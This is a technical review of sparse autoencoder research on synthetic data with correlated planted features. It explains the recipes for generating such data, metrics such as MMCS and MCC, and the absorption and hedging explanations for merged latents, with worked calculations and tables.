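# Correlated planted features and the merged latents that sparse autoencoders learn

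## Planted features, sparse autoencoders and ways to plant correlation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer, trained to rebuild its input from a few active hidden units. Its main use is in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside large neural networks. There, the input is a vector of activations, the numbers that a layer of a language model produces while it processes a word. Researchers hope that each hidden unit, called a latent, will represent one feature, meaning a recognisable property of the text such as being in French or mentioning a dog. The usual working assumption is that a language model represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

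A space of 768 dimensions holds at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably represents far more properties than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that stored more features than they had dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This is called superposition. When directions overlap, reading off one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours. This interference is small when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely present together. Superposition would explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition by giving every feature its own hidden unit.

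It is hard to check whether an SAE has recovered a language model's features, because nobody has a list of the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, report that scores on language-model benchmarks also vary a good deal between training runs, and that a bad score doesn't show what caused it. Researchers therefore plant features. They choose a set of directions, decide how often and how strongly each one fires, add the firing ones together into synthetic activation vectors, and train an SAE on the result. Then they compare what the SAE learned with what they put in. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a lower-bound test because the synthetic data satisfy the working assumption by construction, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a real model. Success is weaker evidence. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural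 Networks*, point out that recovery holds for the chosen generator, and that extending it to a trained network requires knowing how that network's features behave, which researchers don't yet know.

Real concepts are often correlated. Fur tends to appear with ears, a photograph of a dog is rarely also one of a bird, and every golden retriever is a dog. When experimenters plant features with dependences like these, the SAE often learns merged latents, whose directions contain parts of two or more planted features. Researchers have attributed this to the sparsity penalty, to too few latents, and to data that do not uniquely determine the planted features. All three explanations rest on experiments with synthetic data, and small choices in how the data are constructed change what an experiment can show.

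### The network and its training cost

Write a for the input vector. The SAE computes a vector h of latent activations and from it a reconstruction â:

h = σ(E(a − c) + b)

â = Dh + c

Each latent has a row in the encoder matrix E, which is the direction it detects, and a column in the decoder matrix D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. The vectors b and c are biases, and σ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. L0 also refers to the average number of planted features that fire.

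The encoder bias can keep a latent from activating on a feature that overlaps with its own. Suppose two planted directions have a cosine similarity of 0.15, and a latent's encoder row equals the first direction. When only the second feature fires, at strength 1, the latent's input before the bias is 0.15. A bias of −0.2 lowers this to −0.05, so the ReLU outputs zero. When the first feature fires alone at strength 1, the latent still activates, but at 0.8 instead of 1.

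Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise, on average over the data,

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |hⱼ|

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the L1 term, weighted by λ, penalises the total latent activation. Researchers would prefer to penalise L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes in whole-number steps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, so they use L1 instead. Experimenters who use L1 commonly fix every decoder column at length 1, since the SAE could otherwise halve the penalty without changing its output by halving its activations and doubling its decoder columns. Even with this constraint, L1 shrinks activations. A lone latent that should have the value m minimises (m − h)² + λh at h = m − λ/2, so its activation is always slightly too low.

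Other designs drop the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK makes the same selection over a whole batch, so an individual input may use more or fewer than k latents. In both, the experimenter fixes L0, and the training loss is the squared error, sometimes with an auxiliary term to revive latents that never fire. A tied SAE uses the same directions for its encoder and decoder. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, use a tied SAE with a single latent for some of their calculations, because one direction then describes the whole network.

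### Comparing latents with planted directions

The basic measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between a latent's decoder direction w and a planted direction d. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Training leaves latents in no particular order, so scoring the whole SAE requires a rule for which latent to compare with which feature.

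An early choice was the mean max cosine similarity. For each planted feature one takes the best cosine that any latent achieves, and then averages over the features:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wⱼ, dᵢ)

Nothing here prevents one latent from counting as the best match of two features at once. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, closes that gap by a one-to-one assignment. An optimisation procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, pairs latents with features so as to make the total similarity as large as possible, and the score is the mean over the pairs:

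MCC = (1/min(L, N)) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|, summed over matched pairs

with L latents, N planted features and all directions at length 1. Despite the name, no correlation between firing patterns enters into it. It is an average of cosines.

MMCS and MCC both barely drop when an SAE merges a few features. Suppose there are 512 planted features at right angles to one another, and an SAE recovers 508 of them perfectly but merges the other four into two latents, each pointing halfway between its two features. Every merged feature then has a best cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, and the MMCS is 0.998. MCC matches latents to features one-to-one, but even if the feature left unmatched in each pair scores zero, the MCC is still 0.995. Milder mixing is even harder to detect. A latent that points along one feature plus a quarter of another has a cosine of 0.97 with the first and 0.24 with the second. Only the second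 cosine reveals the mixing, and neither average includes it. It is therefore useful for small experiments to report the cosine of every latent with every feature, as most of those on correlated features do.

A latent's decoder column can match a feature perfectly even when the latent does not fire on inputs where the feature is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and report its precision (the fraction of its firings that occur when the feature is present) and recall (the fraction of the feature's firings that it detects). They also report uniqueness, the number of distinct features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. Shi and colleagues cite work by Chanin in which the L0 that gives the best decoder directions differs from the L0 that gives the best firing patterns.

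Reconstruction error doesn't measure how many planted directions an SAE recovers. The survey describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 planted directions in 100 dimensions and SAEs of matching width. Two kinds of SAE, including BatchTopK, explained about 0.67 of the variance in the data, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A TopK SAE in the same setting recovered 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues planted no correlations, so a low recovery score on correlated data is weak evidence that correlation caused the failure unless the experiment includes a control with independent features.

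### Rules for making features depend on each other

All the generators share one form. An activation vector is

a = Σᵢ xᵢdᵢ, with xᵢ = zᵢmᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i fires and 0 if it does not, and mᵢ is its magnitude when it fires. In the independent case each zᵢ is a separate biased coin flip that comes up 1 with probability pᵢ. To plant dependence is to change the joint distribution of the z's. For two features the usual summary is the firing correlation,

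φ = (P(both) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

**Correlated and anticorrelated sets.** Elhage and colleagues start from features that are zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. In a correlated set, a single draw determines whether all the features are zero or all are nonzero, so φ equals 1 within the set. In an anticorrelated set, all the features are zero with probability S; otherwise, one chosen at random takes a uniform value and the rest are zero. Features in an anticorrelated set never fire together, but φ is only slightly negative when they are rare, because rare features would seldom fire together even if they were independent. If each fires with probability p, then φ = −p/(1 − p), which is about −0.05 for features present on 5% of inputs.

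**Conditional firing probabilities.** Chanin and colleagues use two features, f₁ and f₂, at right angles in 50 dimensions, each firing with magnitude 1. They fix P(f₁) at 0.25 and choose the probabilities that f₂ fires when f₁ is present and when it is absent. With probabilities (0.2, 0), f₂ fires on 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 of inputs, always together with f₁, so P(both) is also 0.05. If the features were independent, P(both) would be 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. Dividing the difference, 0.0375, by √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0944 gives a correlation of 0.40. The table also includes their other two settings and, for comparison, an independent pair.

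| Setting | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ given not f₁) | P(f₂) | P(both) | φ | Share of f₂'s firings with f₁ present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child of f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 40% |
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 25% |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.025 | −0.11 | 14% |

These correlations are modest. In the first three rows, both features are active together on 5% of inputs, and the rows differ only in how often f₂ is active without f₁. The overall frequency of f₂ therefore also varies across the rows, from 0.05 to 0.2. Because differences between rows reflect frequency as much as correlation, an experiment meant to isolate correlation would have to hold P(f₂) fixed.

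**Parent and child.** The first row of the table is a hierarchy, since f₂ fires only if f₁ does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build whole trees of this kind. They first decide for every feature whether it would fire, and then multiply each child's value by 1 if its parent is active and by 0 if it is not:

x_child ← x_child · 1[x_parent > 0]

The gate makes children fire less often than their nominal rates. For example, a child set to fire 20% of the time under a parent that fires 25% of the time actually fires 5% of the time. The benchmark raises the nominal rates to compensate. It also makes siblings mutually exclusive by picking one at random when several children of the same parent would fire and switching off the rest. The standard configuration has 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent, and these trees contain 10,880 of the 16,384 features.

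A correlation coefficient is a poor guide to whether a hierarchy is present. For a child with rate p_c under a parent with rate p_p,

φ = √(p_c(1 − p_p) / (p_p(1 − p_c)))

If a parent feature fires on 25% of inputs and its child fires on 0.5%, their correlation is 0.12. That is slightly less than the correlation of the loosely correlated pair in the table, although the child never fires without its parent. Experimenters therefore have to report a hierarchy by stating which combinations of features are impossible.

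**A correlation matrix.** Setting conditional probabilities by hand is practical for two features and hopeless for 16,384, which form about 134 million pairs. For the dependences outside the trees, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a vector g from a multivariate normal distribution with correlation matrix Σ and let feature i fire when gᵢ exceeds a threshold:

zᵢ = 1 if gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), otherwise 0

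Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so each feature keeps its intended rate pᵢ whatever the correlations in Σ. Building Σ from a few shared factors, as Σ = FFᵀ + diag(δ), avoids storing the full matrix. F has one row per feature and 25 columns in the standard configuration, and δ brings each feature's variance up to 1. Two features correlate to the extent that they load on the same factors.

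The correlation between two features' firings is weaker than the corresponding entry of Σ. A normal correlation of 0.5 becomes a firing correlation of one third if each feature fires half the time, and about 0.2 if each fires 5% of the time.

An older recipe also starts from a correlated normal vector. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge described it in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They draw g from a normal distribution with a random covariance matrix and convert each entry to uᵢ = Φ(gᵢ), a number between 0 and 1. They then shrink these numbers exponentially with the feature's index, so that some features are common and others rare, and rescale them so that five features are active on average. The resulting numbers are firing probabilities, and a separate coin flip for each feature decides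 whether it fires.

Those last coin flips remove nearly all of the correlation. Suppose the shrinking and rescaling multiply uᵢ by a constant, which is the simplest reading of the recipe. In the extreme case of two features whose u's are always identical and which each fire at an average rate p, the firing correlation is p/(3(1 − p)). This is 0.003 for features present on 1% of inputs, about the average when five out of 512 are active, and only 0.04 for features present on 10%. The calculation also assumes a fresh draw of g for every data point. The description mentions a single sample, and if that means one draw for the whole dataset, the features fire independently. The newer benchmark avoids the problem by thresholding g directly.

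**Active groups.** Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, split 512 features in 256 dimensions into 12 groups. For each data point, their rule picks one group at random and then K = 3 features within it, with probabilities that decay exponentially with the feature's index. Under this rule, features in the same group tend to fire together and never fire with features from other groups. The rule would give 3 active features per input, but the paper reports 36 and sets k to 36 in its TopK SAEs, which would be correct if all 12 groups contributed three features each time.

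The two versions plant opposite correlations between features in the same group. If, for simplicity, all features in a group are equally likely to fire, a feature under the one-group rule fires on 0.6% of all inputs but on 4.8% of inputs where another given feature in its group fires, which is eight times as often. If all twelve groups are active, the feature fires on 7.0% of all inputs but on only 4.8% of inputs where the other feature fires, because each group has three places and the other feature has taken one. Anyone using the paper's results as evidence about positively correlated features would first have to check the code to see which rule produced the data.

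**One feature from each of several exclusive sets.** Let one set hold the colours red, green and blue, and another the shapes circle, square and triangle. For every data point, pick one member of each set at random and add up their directions:

a = Σₛ d(s, jₛ), with jₛ uniform over the members of set s

Exactly two of the six features fire each time, one from each set, in one of nine equally likely combinations. The correlation is −1/2 within a set and zero between the sets. Knowing whether "blue" fires therefore doesn't help predict whether "square" fires, and a correlation between the two cannot explain a latent that represents "blue square". In the anticorrelated sets of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, sometimes no feature in a set fires. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), by Anders and colleagues, uses data from composed sets of this kind.

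### Correlated firing and correlated magnitude

All these rules determine whether features fire. How strongly they fire is chosen separately, so two features can be linked in whether they fire but independent in magnitude, or the reverse. In the correlated sets of Elhage and colleagues, the features always fire together but their magnitudes are independent. If such a pair is active on a fraction q of inputs, the correlation between the values x₁ and x₂ is 3(1 − q)/(4 − 3q), which never exceeds 0.75 even though φ is always 1.

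What an SAE could recover depends heavily on how the features' magnitudes are set. If two planted features always fire together, each at magnitude exactly 1, only the sum of their directions, d₁ + d₂, appears in the data, and no method can distinguish that from a single longer feature. If their magnitudes are independent, the data points spread over a parallelogram whose edges run along d₁ and d₂, so the planted directions are visible in the data. Chanin and colleagues fix every magnitude at 1 but let f₁ fire without f₂ in all their settings, which also keeps the features distinguishable in principle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw magnitudes separately from firings, from a normal distribution cut off at zero. They then optionally scale a child's magnitude by its parent's, reasoning that a stronger "dog" should bring a stronger "golden retriever". Their standard configuration uses this scaling,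 so parents and children are linked in both firing and magnitude, and results from that configuration can't be used to determine which link mattered.

### Directions fixed by hand and directions learned by a network

The remaining choice is where the directions dᵢ come from. In most of the work above, the experimenter sets them. Chanin and colleagues use random orthogonal directions. Conjecture sampled 512 directions uniformly from the sphere in 256 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start from random directions, then push them apart by gradient descent on the sum of squared overlaps until a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.

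One can instead train a small compressing network and let it choose, as Elhage and colleagues did. Their network takes the list x of feature values, squeezes it into fewer dimensions and tries to get it back:

v = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀv + b)

The training loss is the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. After training, column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and the vectors v stand in for a language model's activations.

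The difficulty is that correlations affect how such a network arranges its features, even before an SAE is trained on it. Elhage and colleagues found that, where there is room, the network puts correlated features at right angles, so that features likely to fire together do not interfere with each other. They saw this strongly in a larger network with two correlated sets, where the network as a whole was in superposition but each set taken alone was nearly orthogonal. With less room, the network places correlated features side by side, favoring positive overlap over negative. With too little room, it collapses them. If two correlated features a and b must share one dimension, the network stores their sum, (a + b)/√2, and discards their difference, (a − b)/√2. It tends to point anticorrelated features in opposite directions.

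The sampling rule explains why the network tends to store the sum. For two features that are always on or off together, with independent uniform magnitudes, the mean square of the sum component is seven times that of the difference. Storing only the sum loses one eighth of the total squared magnitude, whereas storing a and dropping b loses half. Elhage and colleagues showed the transition with six features in three such pairs and two hidden dimensions. When the features were very sparse, the six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became denser, the directions in each pair gradually moved together, until the network matched principal component analysis, the standard linear method that keeps only the directions of greatest variance.

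If an SAE trained on the vectors v from a collapsed network learns a latent for a + b, that latent is merged according to the experimenter's list of features. But it correctly describes the vectors, because the network had already merged the two features. Setting the directions by hand rules this out. However, a language model learns its directions, and if it places correlated features at right angles as the small networks did, random directions make the SAE's task harder than it is in practice. Exactly orthogonal directions, as in the two-feature experiments of Chanin and colleagues, avoid both problems but involve no superposition. They are the cleanest choice for testing whether the SAE itself merges features. When an experiment does use a compressing network, the columns of W show whether the features were still separate when the SAE received them.

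### The first recovery result

Much of the later work started from the 2022 report from Conjecture. The researchers had not expected a plain SAE with an L1 penalty to find planted features. They thought it might reach a low reconstruction error using directions largely unrelated to the planted ones. On their synthetic data, it recovered the planted directions almost completely when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Below that range, the SAE still reconstructed the data well but recovered the features badly, which is another reason not to judge SAEs by reconstruction. SAEs with more latents than planted features, up to eight times as many, scored nearly as well as those with equal numbers.

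Wider SAEs needed a larger L1 coefficient, though some of that increase was probably an artefact. One author later regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which weakens the penalty as the SAE grows.

Researchers have treated the report as a demonstration that SAEs recover planted features, and it is a good one for nearly independent features. It is weak evidence about correlated features. The recipe was meant to include correlations, but the final coin flips left them close to zero, and the report lists the level of correlation among the things not explored. The score was the MMCS averaged over all 512 features, which can stay above 0.99 even when several pairs are completely merged. The report acknowledges that work on stronger correlations would need a better measure. It also predicts, in a discussion of how to tell that an SAE is too small, that a narrow SAE would learn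 either combinations of features, "likely correlated" ones, or only the most common features, but it does not test which.

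## The view that the sparsity penalty rewards composed latents

An SAE's training loss has no term for the planted features. In the LessWrong post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), Demian Till argued that the L1 penalty can therefore favour the wrong latents. If two features often fire together, an SAE can lower its L1 penalty by giving the combination its own latent.

If two planted features with orthogonal unit directions d₁ and d₂ both fire at magnitude 1, the input is d₁ + d₂. Separate latents each need an activation of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2. A composed latent along (d₁ + d₂)/√2 reconstructs the same input with a single activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the losses differ only in the penalty, which is 29% lower for the composed latent. Till's post makes this argument with diagrams, and a reader's comment under *Sparse autoencoders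 find composed features in small toy models* gives the ratio of 2 to √2.

The triangle inequality turns this into a general rule. If decoder columns of length 1 rebuild an input a exactly, then

Σⱼ hⱼ ≥ ‖a‖

and the two sides are equal only when every active latent points along a. The cheapest latent for any input is one aimed straight at it. As the same commenter remarks, something like this is also why researchers expect L1 to find planted features in the first place. When features fire one at a time, the inputs lie along the planted directions, and so do the cheapest latents. When features fire together, the inputs lie between the planted directions, and the same preference pulls latents there.

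### When a composed latent costs no accuracy

A composed latent saves nothing if the latents for the separate features fire alongside it. Till points out that the encoder therefore needs inhibitory weights, which silence the separate latents when both features are present. One reader asked what biases would achieve this, and another supplied a worked example. For features that are either absent or at magnitude 1, with x₁ and x₂ as their values, these three latents are enough:

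h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₁₂ = √2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

If only feature 1 fires, the activations are 1, 0 and 0. If both fire, they are 0, 0 and √2. The average L1 cost of the pair falls from

P(1 only) + P(2 only) + 2P(both)

to

P(1 only) + P(2 only) + √2 P(both)

which is a saving of 0.59 P(both). (At ordinary values of λ, the shrinkage that L1 causes doesn't change which solution is cheaper.) No correlation appears in the formula. Two independent features that each fire on 20% of inputs fire together on 4%, and a latent for the combination lowers their cost from 0.40 to 0.377. Positive correlation makes the saving larger by raising P(both), but an SAE with a latent to spare gains from composing any two features that ever coincide.

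The colours and shapes described earlier are a more extreme case, because every input contains one of each. With six latents for the three colours and three shapes, the sparsity penalty is 2 per input. With nine composed latents, including one for "blue square", it is 1.41.

Without a spare latent, the result depends on which inputs occur. Suppose the SAE has two latents for two features, and each feature sometimes fires alone. The latents then have to rebuild d₁, d₂ and d₁ + d₂ using only nonnegative activations. This requires the wedge between their directions to contain the whole quarter-plane between d₁ and d₂. The planted pair forms the narrowest such wedge, and any wider one has a higher L1 penalty. Moving the latents closer together would lower the penalty on d₁ + d₂, but they could no longer rebuild both d₁ and d₂.

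If feature 2 never fires without feature 1, the two form a hierarchy, with feature 1 as the parent and feature 2 as the child. No input then lies along d₂, so the wedge only has to extend from d₁ to the diagonal, and one latent can point along d₁ and the other along (d₁ + d₂)/√2. Suppose the parent fires alone on 30% of inputs and both features fire on 10%. With latents along d₁ and d₂, the average sparsity penalty is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.50. With latents along d₁ and the joint direction, it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.44, and reconstruction is still perfect. The average number of active latents also falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

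Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this outcome absorption, after finding a language-model latent for words starting with S that stayed silent on "short". Their appendix proves that the objective favours it, using a family of solutions that runs continuously from the planted pair to full absorption. A parameter δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction moves into the child's decoder column:

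| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | d₁ − δd₂ | d₁ |
| Child's latent | d₂ | d₂ + δd₁ |

When both features fire, the parent's latent has activation 1 − δ and the child's latent supplies the missing δ. Reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the L1 penalty is P(parent alone) + (2 − δ)P(both), which falls steadily as δ rises. The proof overstates this reduction because it lets the child's column grow to length √2, so the penalty for a fully composed latent is 1 instead of 1.41. With columns held at length 1, the penalty on inputs with both features becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). In the worked example, the average penalty then falls from 0.50 at δ = 0 to 0.46 at δ = 0.5 and 0.44 at δ = 1. Even with this correction, every small step along this path from the planted features towards absorption lowers the training loss.

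### A composed latent in place of a rare feature

Till's own example is less favourable to composition because it gives an SAE three latents for three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and feature 3 is rare. Till argues that the SAE may use two latents for features 1 and 2 firing separately and the third for the two firing together. Feature 3 would then have no latent, and someone inspecting the trained SAE would not learn that it exists.

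This arrangement does cost accuracy. Ignoring shrinkage, an unrepresented feature of magnitude 1 adds 1 to the squared error each time it fires and saves λ in penalty. The composed latent saves 0.59λ each time features 1 and 2 coincide. The objective prefers to drop feature 3 when

P(1 and 2) / P(3) > (1 − λ) / 0.59λ

At λ = 0.1 the common pair has to occur about 15 times as often as the rare feature, and at λ = 0.01 about 170 times as often. A large SAE trained on text could easily meet the condition for λ = 0.1.

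A smaller λ protects feature 3, but Till replies that it also weakens the pressure towards sparse latents, and that there may be no value of λ that both protects the feature and keeps the latents sparse. Tuning λ helps even less with hierarchies and spare latents, because the composed latent adds no error in those cases and so gives a lower loss at any positive λ.

Widening the SAE would make room for feature 3, but Till worries that the extra latents may instead represent further combinations of features 1 and 2, in different proportions. If feature 1 fires at 1 and feature 2 at 0.5, the sparsity penalty is 1.5 with the planted pair, 1.21 with the diagonal latent and feature 1's own latent, and 1.12 with a new latent aimed exactly at this mixture. Each extra latent reduces the penalty by a smaller amount, but still reduces it. However, to get the full benefit when magnitudes vary freely,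 the diagonal latent's activation would have to follow whichever of the two magnitudes is smaller, and a single ReLU applied to a weighted sum cannot compute that.

Till presents feature splitting as evidence that SAEs learn composed latents in practice. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found that wider SAEs learn narrower latents. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while one with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that wider SAEs were approaching a finer set of real features. Till interprets the narrow latents as combinations of "the", mathematics and a topic. The observation fits both interpretations, so it is only weak evidence for Till's.

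### Absorption in a four-feature model

The hierarchical prediction is easy to test with planted features. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024), by the group behind the absorption paper, uses four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, all firing at magnitude 1. Feature 0 fires on 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 each fire on 5%. The SAE has four latents, an L1 penalty and separate encoder and decoder weights, and it trains on 100 million synthetic activations.

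When all four features fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then let feature 1 fire only on inputs where feature 0 fired, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. Because no firing rate changed, the dependence alone accounts for the difference between the two runs. The SAE now learned the following latents, as *A is for Absorption* summarises them:

| Latent | Encoder responds to | Decoder adds |
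|---|---|---|
| 0 | Feature 0, unless feature 1 is present | Feature 0 |
| 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 0 + feature 1 |
| 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 3 |
| 3 | Feature 2 | Feature 2 |

Latent 0 has a perfect decoder direction but fails to activate on a fifth of the inputs that contain feature 0. The activations closely match the calculation. When feature 0 fires alone, latent 0 has an activation of 0.99. When features 0 and 1 fire together, latent 0 does not activate and latent 1 has an activation of 1.42, almost exactly √2. At these firing rates, absorption lowers the pair's average L1 penalty from 0.30 to 0.27. Absorption also requires the encoder and decoder to differ, so it cannot occur in a tied SAE.

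The parent and child still showed the same pattern when the features overlapped. The researchers repeated the test with ten features in nine dimensions, where any two directions had a cosine similarity of about ±0.1, and raised the L1 coefficient to 0.03.

Absorption is incomplete when feature magnitudes vary, because a composed latent adds its two features in a fixed ratio. The researchers varied the strength of the parent, feature 0, around 1 (the post gives 0.1 as the standard deviation, the paper as the variance). In the paper's run, when both features fired at 1, the child's latent activated at 1.27 and the parent's latent at 0.22. With the parent feature at 0.9, its latent dropped to 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire. These numbers imply that the child's latent always adds about 0.78 of the parent's direction and the parent's latent supplies the rest when more is needed. The paper calls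 this partial absorption.

The parent's strength can therefore vary relative to the child's without absorption adding reconstruction error. The parent only has to be present in some minimum proportion to the child, and the child's latent can absorb that much. Partial absorption can also lower the L1 penalty without reducing the number of active latents, although the two usually fall together. With both features at 1, it lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.49, but two latents are still active. The L1 calculation accounts for this case, but the common explanation that absorption lets one latent replace two does not.

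Full absorption reduces the number of active latents, so it can help an SAE that has no L1 term. *A is for Absorption* reports a BatchTopK SAE trained on twelve orthogonal features. Ten fire independently, each on 15% of inputs. The parent fires on 40% of inputs, and the child fires on 60% of the parent's inputs. Absorption appeared clearly at k = 2. On average, 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14 planted features fire per input, so a separate latent for each feature would exceed the budget of 2, and absorption lowers the requirement to 1.90. The experiment shows that a limit on active latents can produce absorption without L1, but it does not show whether absorption would occur with a k large enough for the planted features.

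### A combination latent for independent features

A later paper, *OrtSAE*, distinguishes absorption from composition, in which independent features merge. The spare-latent calculation predicts composition, and *Broken Latents* (2024), by Till and a co-author posting as chanind, tests this directly. In its setup, four orthogonal features in 20 dimensions fire independently, each on 20% of inputs and at magnitude 1. The SAE has eight latents and untied weights. Ideally it would use four latents and leave the other four dead.

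After training, two latents were dead, one duplicated another, and one represented features 0 and 1 together. Each of these features also had its own latent, which did not fire whenever the combination latent did, as in the three-latent scheme above. Neither correlation nor a shortage of latents can explain this, because the features were uncorrelated and the SAE had twice as many latents as it needed.

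The combination latent lowers the average L1 penalty by only about 3%, from 0.80 to 0.777. A second one, for features 2 and 3, would have lowered it by the same amount again, and the SAE had dead latents available for it. With 15 latents, one for every non-empty combination of the four features, the penalty could fall to 0.67. Training therefore moved toward the optimum but stopped well short of it.

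Till's argument concerns the training objective, not which solution gradient descent will find. He drew the same distinction in a comment on the composed-features experiments. He wrote that his post had been about the mismatch between the objective and what researchers want, but that few of the SAEs in those experiments came close even to what he took to be the objective's optimum. He thought the very small number of dimensions might be trapping them in local minima.

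### Features that only tend to fire together

Most correlated features do not form strict hierarchies. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* relaxes the hierarchy slightly by letting feature 1 fire without feature 0 in 5% of its appearances. When feature 1 fires alone, a fully composed latent reconstructs it with an activation of 0.71 and leaves a squared error of 0.5.

At an L1 coefficient of 0.005, the SAE mixed the features only partly. The parent's latent weakened from 1.00 to 0.61 when both features fired, but it didn't switch off. At 0.02 it did switch off, and the child's latent activated at 1.40 with both features and 0.70 with feature 1 alone, as expected from a latent halfway between them. The post doesn't explain why that latent's encoder row also contained some of feature 0. A likely reason is that the latent's activation has to double when feature 0 joins feature 1, which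 requires a positive weight on feature 0.

The same trade-off can be worked out for weaker correlations. Let the SAE have one latent per feature, and tilt feature 2's decoder column slightly, so that it points along d₂ + cd₁. When both features fire, the tilt lowers the L1 cost by about c. When feature 2 fires alone, it adds a squared error of about c². The change in training cost is therefore

c² P(2 only) − λc P(both)

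which is smallest at

c = λ P(both) / 2P(2 only)

Some mixing is optimal at any positive λ, even for independent features, but it is usually tiny. In the earlier table, the positively correlated pair fires together on 5% of inputs and its second feature fires alone on 7.5%, so c = λ/3. At λ = 0.01, c is about 0.003, which is too small to see in a plot of cosine similarities. For the independent pair in that table, c = λ/6. Mixing becomes substantial only when λ is large or when feature 2 hardly ever fires alone. In the 95% experiment, for example, c = 9.5λ.

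Even there, the formula gives tilts of only 0.05 and 0.19 for the two L1 coefficients, whereas the activations imply about 0.4 and 1. The training code may weight the two loss terms differently from the formula, so the experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect better than its size. Either way, if an SAE has a latent for every feature and a light penalty, merging features that are merely correlated barely lowers its loss. If such an SAE, or one trained with no sparsity penalty, still mixes them strongly, the mixing must have another cause.

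## The view that reconstruction with too few latents causes mixing

An SAE with fewer latents than planted features can't represent them all separately. Chanin and colleagues argue that if a feature without a latent is correlated with one that has a latent, the SAE will mix a little of the missing feature into that latent, because this lowers the squared error. They call this hedging. Their argument doesn't use the sparsity penalty, so hedging should occur even when the L1 coefficient is zero.

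### One latent for two features

Their basic experiment plants the two features from the earlier table on conditional firing and uses an SAE with a single latent. Ideally, the latent would represent only f₁, the more common feature.

When the two features fired independently, it did. The encoder and decoder both pointed along f₁ and contained none of f₂. The decoder bias, however, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction, had learned the direction of f₂ at a magnitude of 0.2. The data contained no constant component, so the bias should have been zero. But f₂ fires on 20% of inputs, and always guessing a magnitude of u for it gives an average squared error of

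0.8u² + 0.2(1 − u)²

which is smallest at u = 0.2. The SAE accepts a small error on the 80% of inputs without f₂ in return for a smaller error on the other 20%, and the average falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Chanin and colleagues consistently found that the bias picks up features that have no latent. They suggest thinking of it as the latent of a feature that is always on, which would make every other feature its child.

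Similar reasoning predicts what the latent will learn in the other settings. Suppose it activates at 1 exactly when f₁ is present. The reconstruction along f₂'s direction can then take only two values: u when f₁ is absent and u + s when it is present, where s is the amount of f₂ in the decoder column. Squared error is smallest when each value equals the average of f₂ over the inputs in question, which gives

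u = P(f₂ given not f₁)

s = P(f₂ given f₁) − P(f₂ given not f₁)

So the latent should gain a positive amount of f₂ when the correlation is positive and a negative amount when it is negative. In the trained SAEs, the f₂ component had the predicted sign in every setting.

| Setting | Predicted f₂ in bias (u) | Predicted f₂ in latent (s) | Mixing in the trained latent | Removed by a stronger L1 penalty? |
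|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0 | None | No mixing to remove |
| f₂ is a child of f₁ | 0 | 0.2 | Positive | No |
| Positive correlation | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive | Yes, at a coefficient of 0.1 |
| Negative correlation | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative | No |

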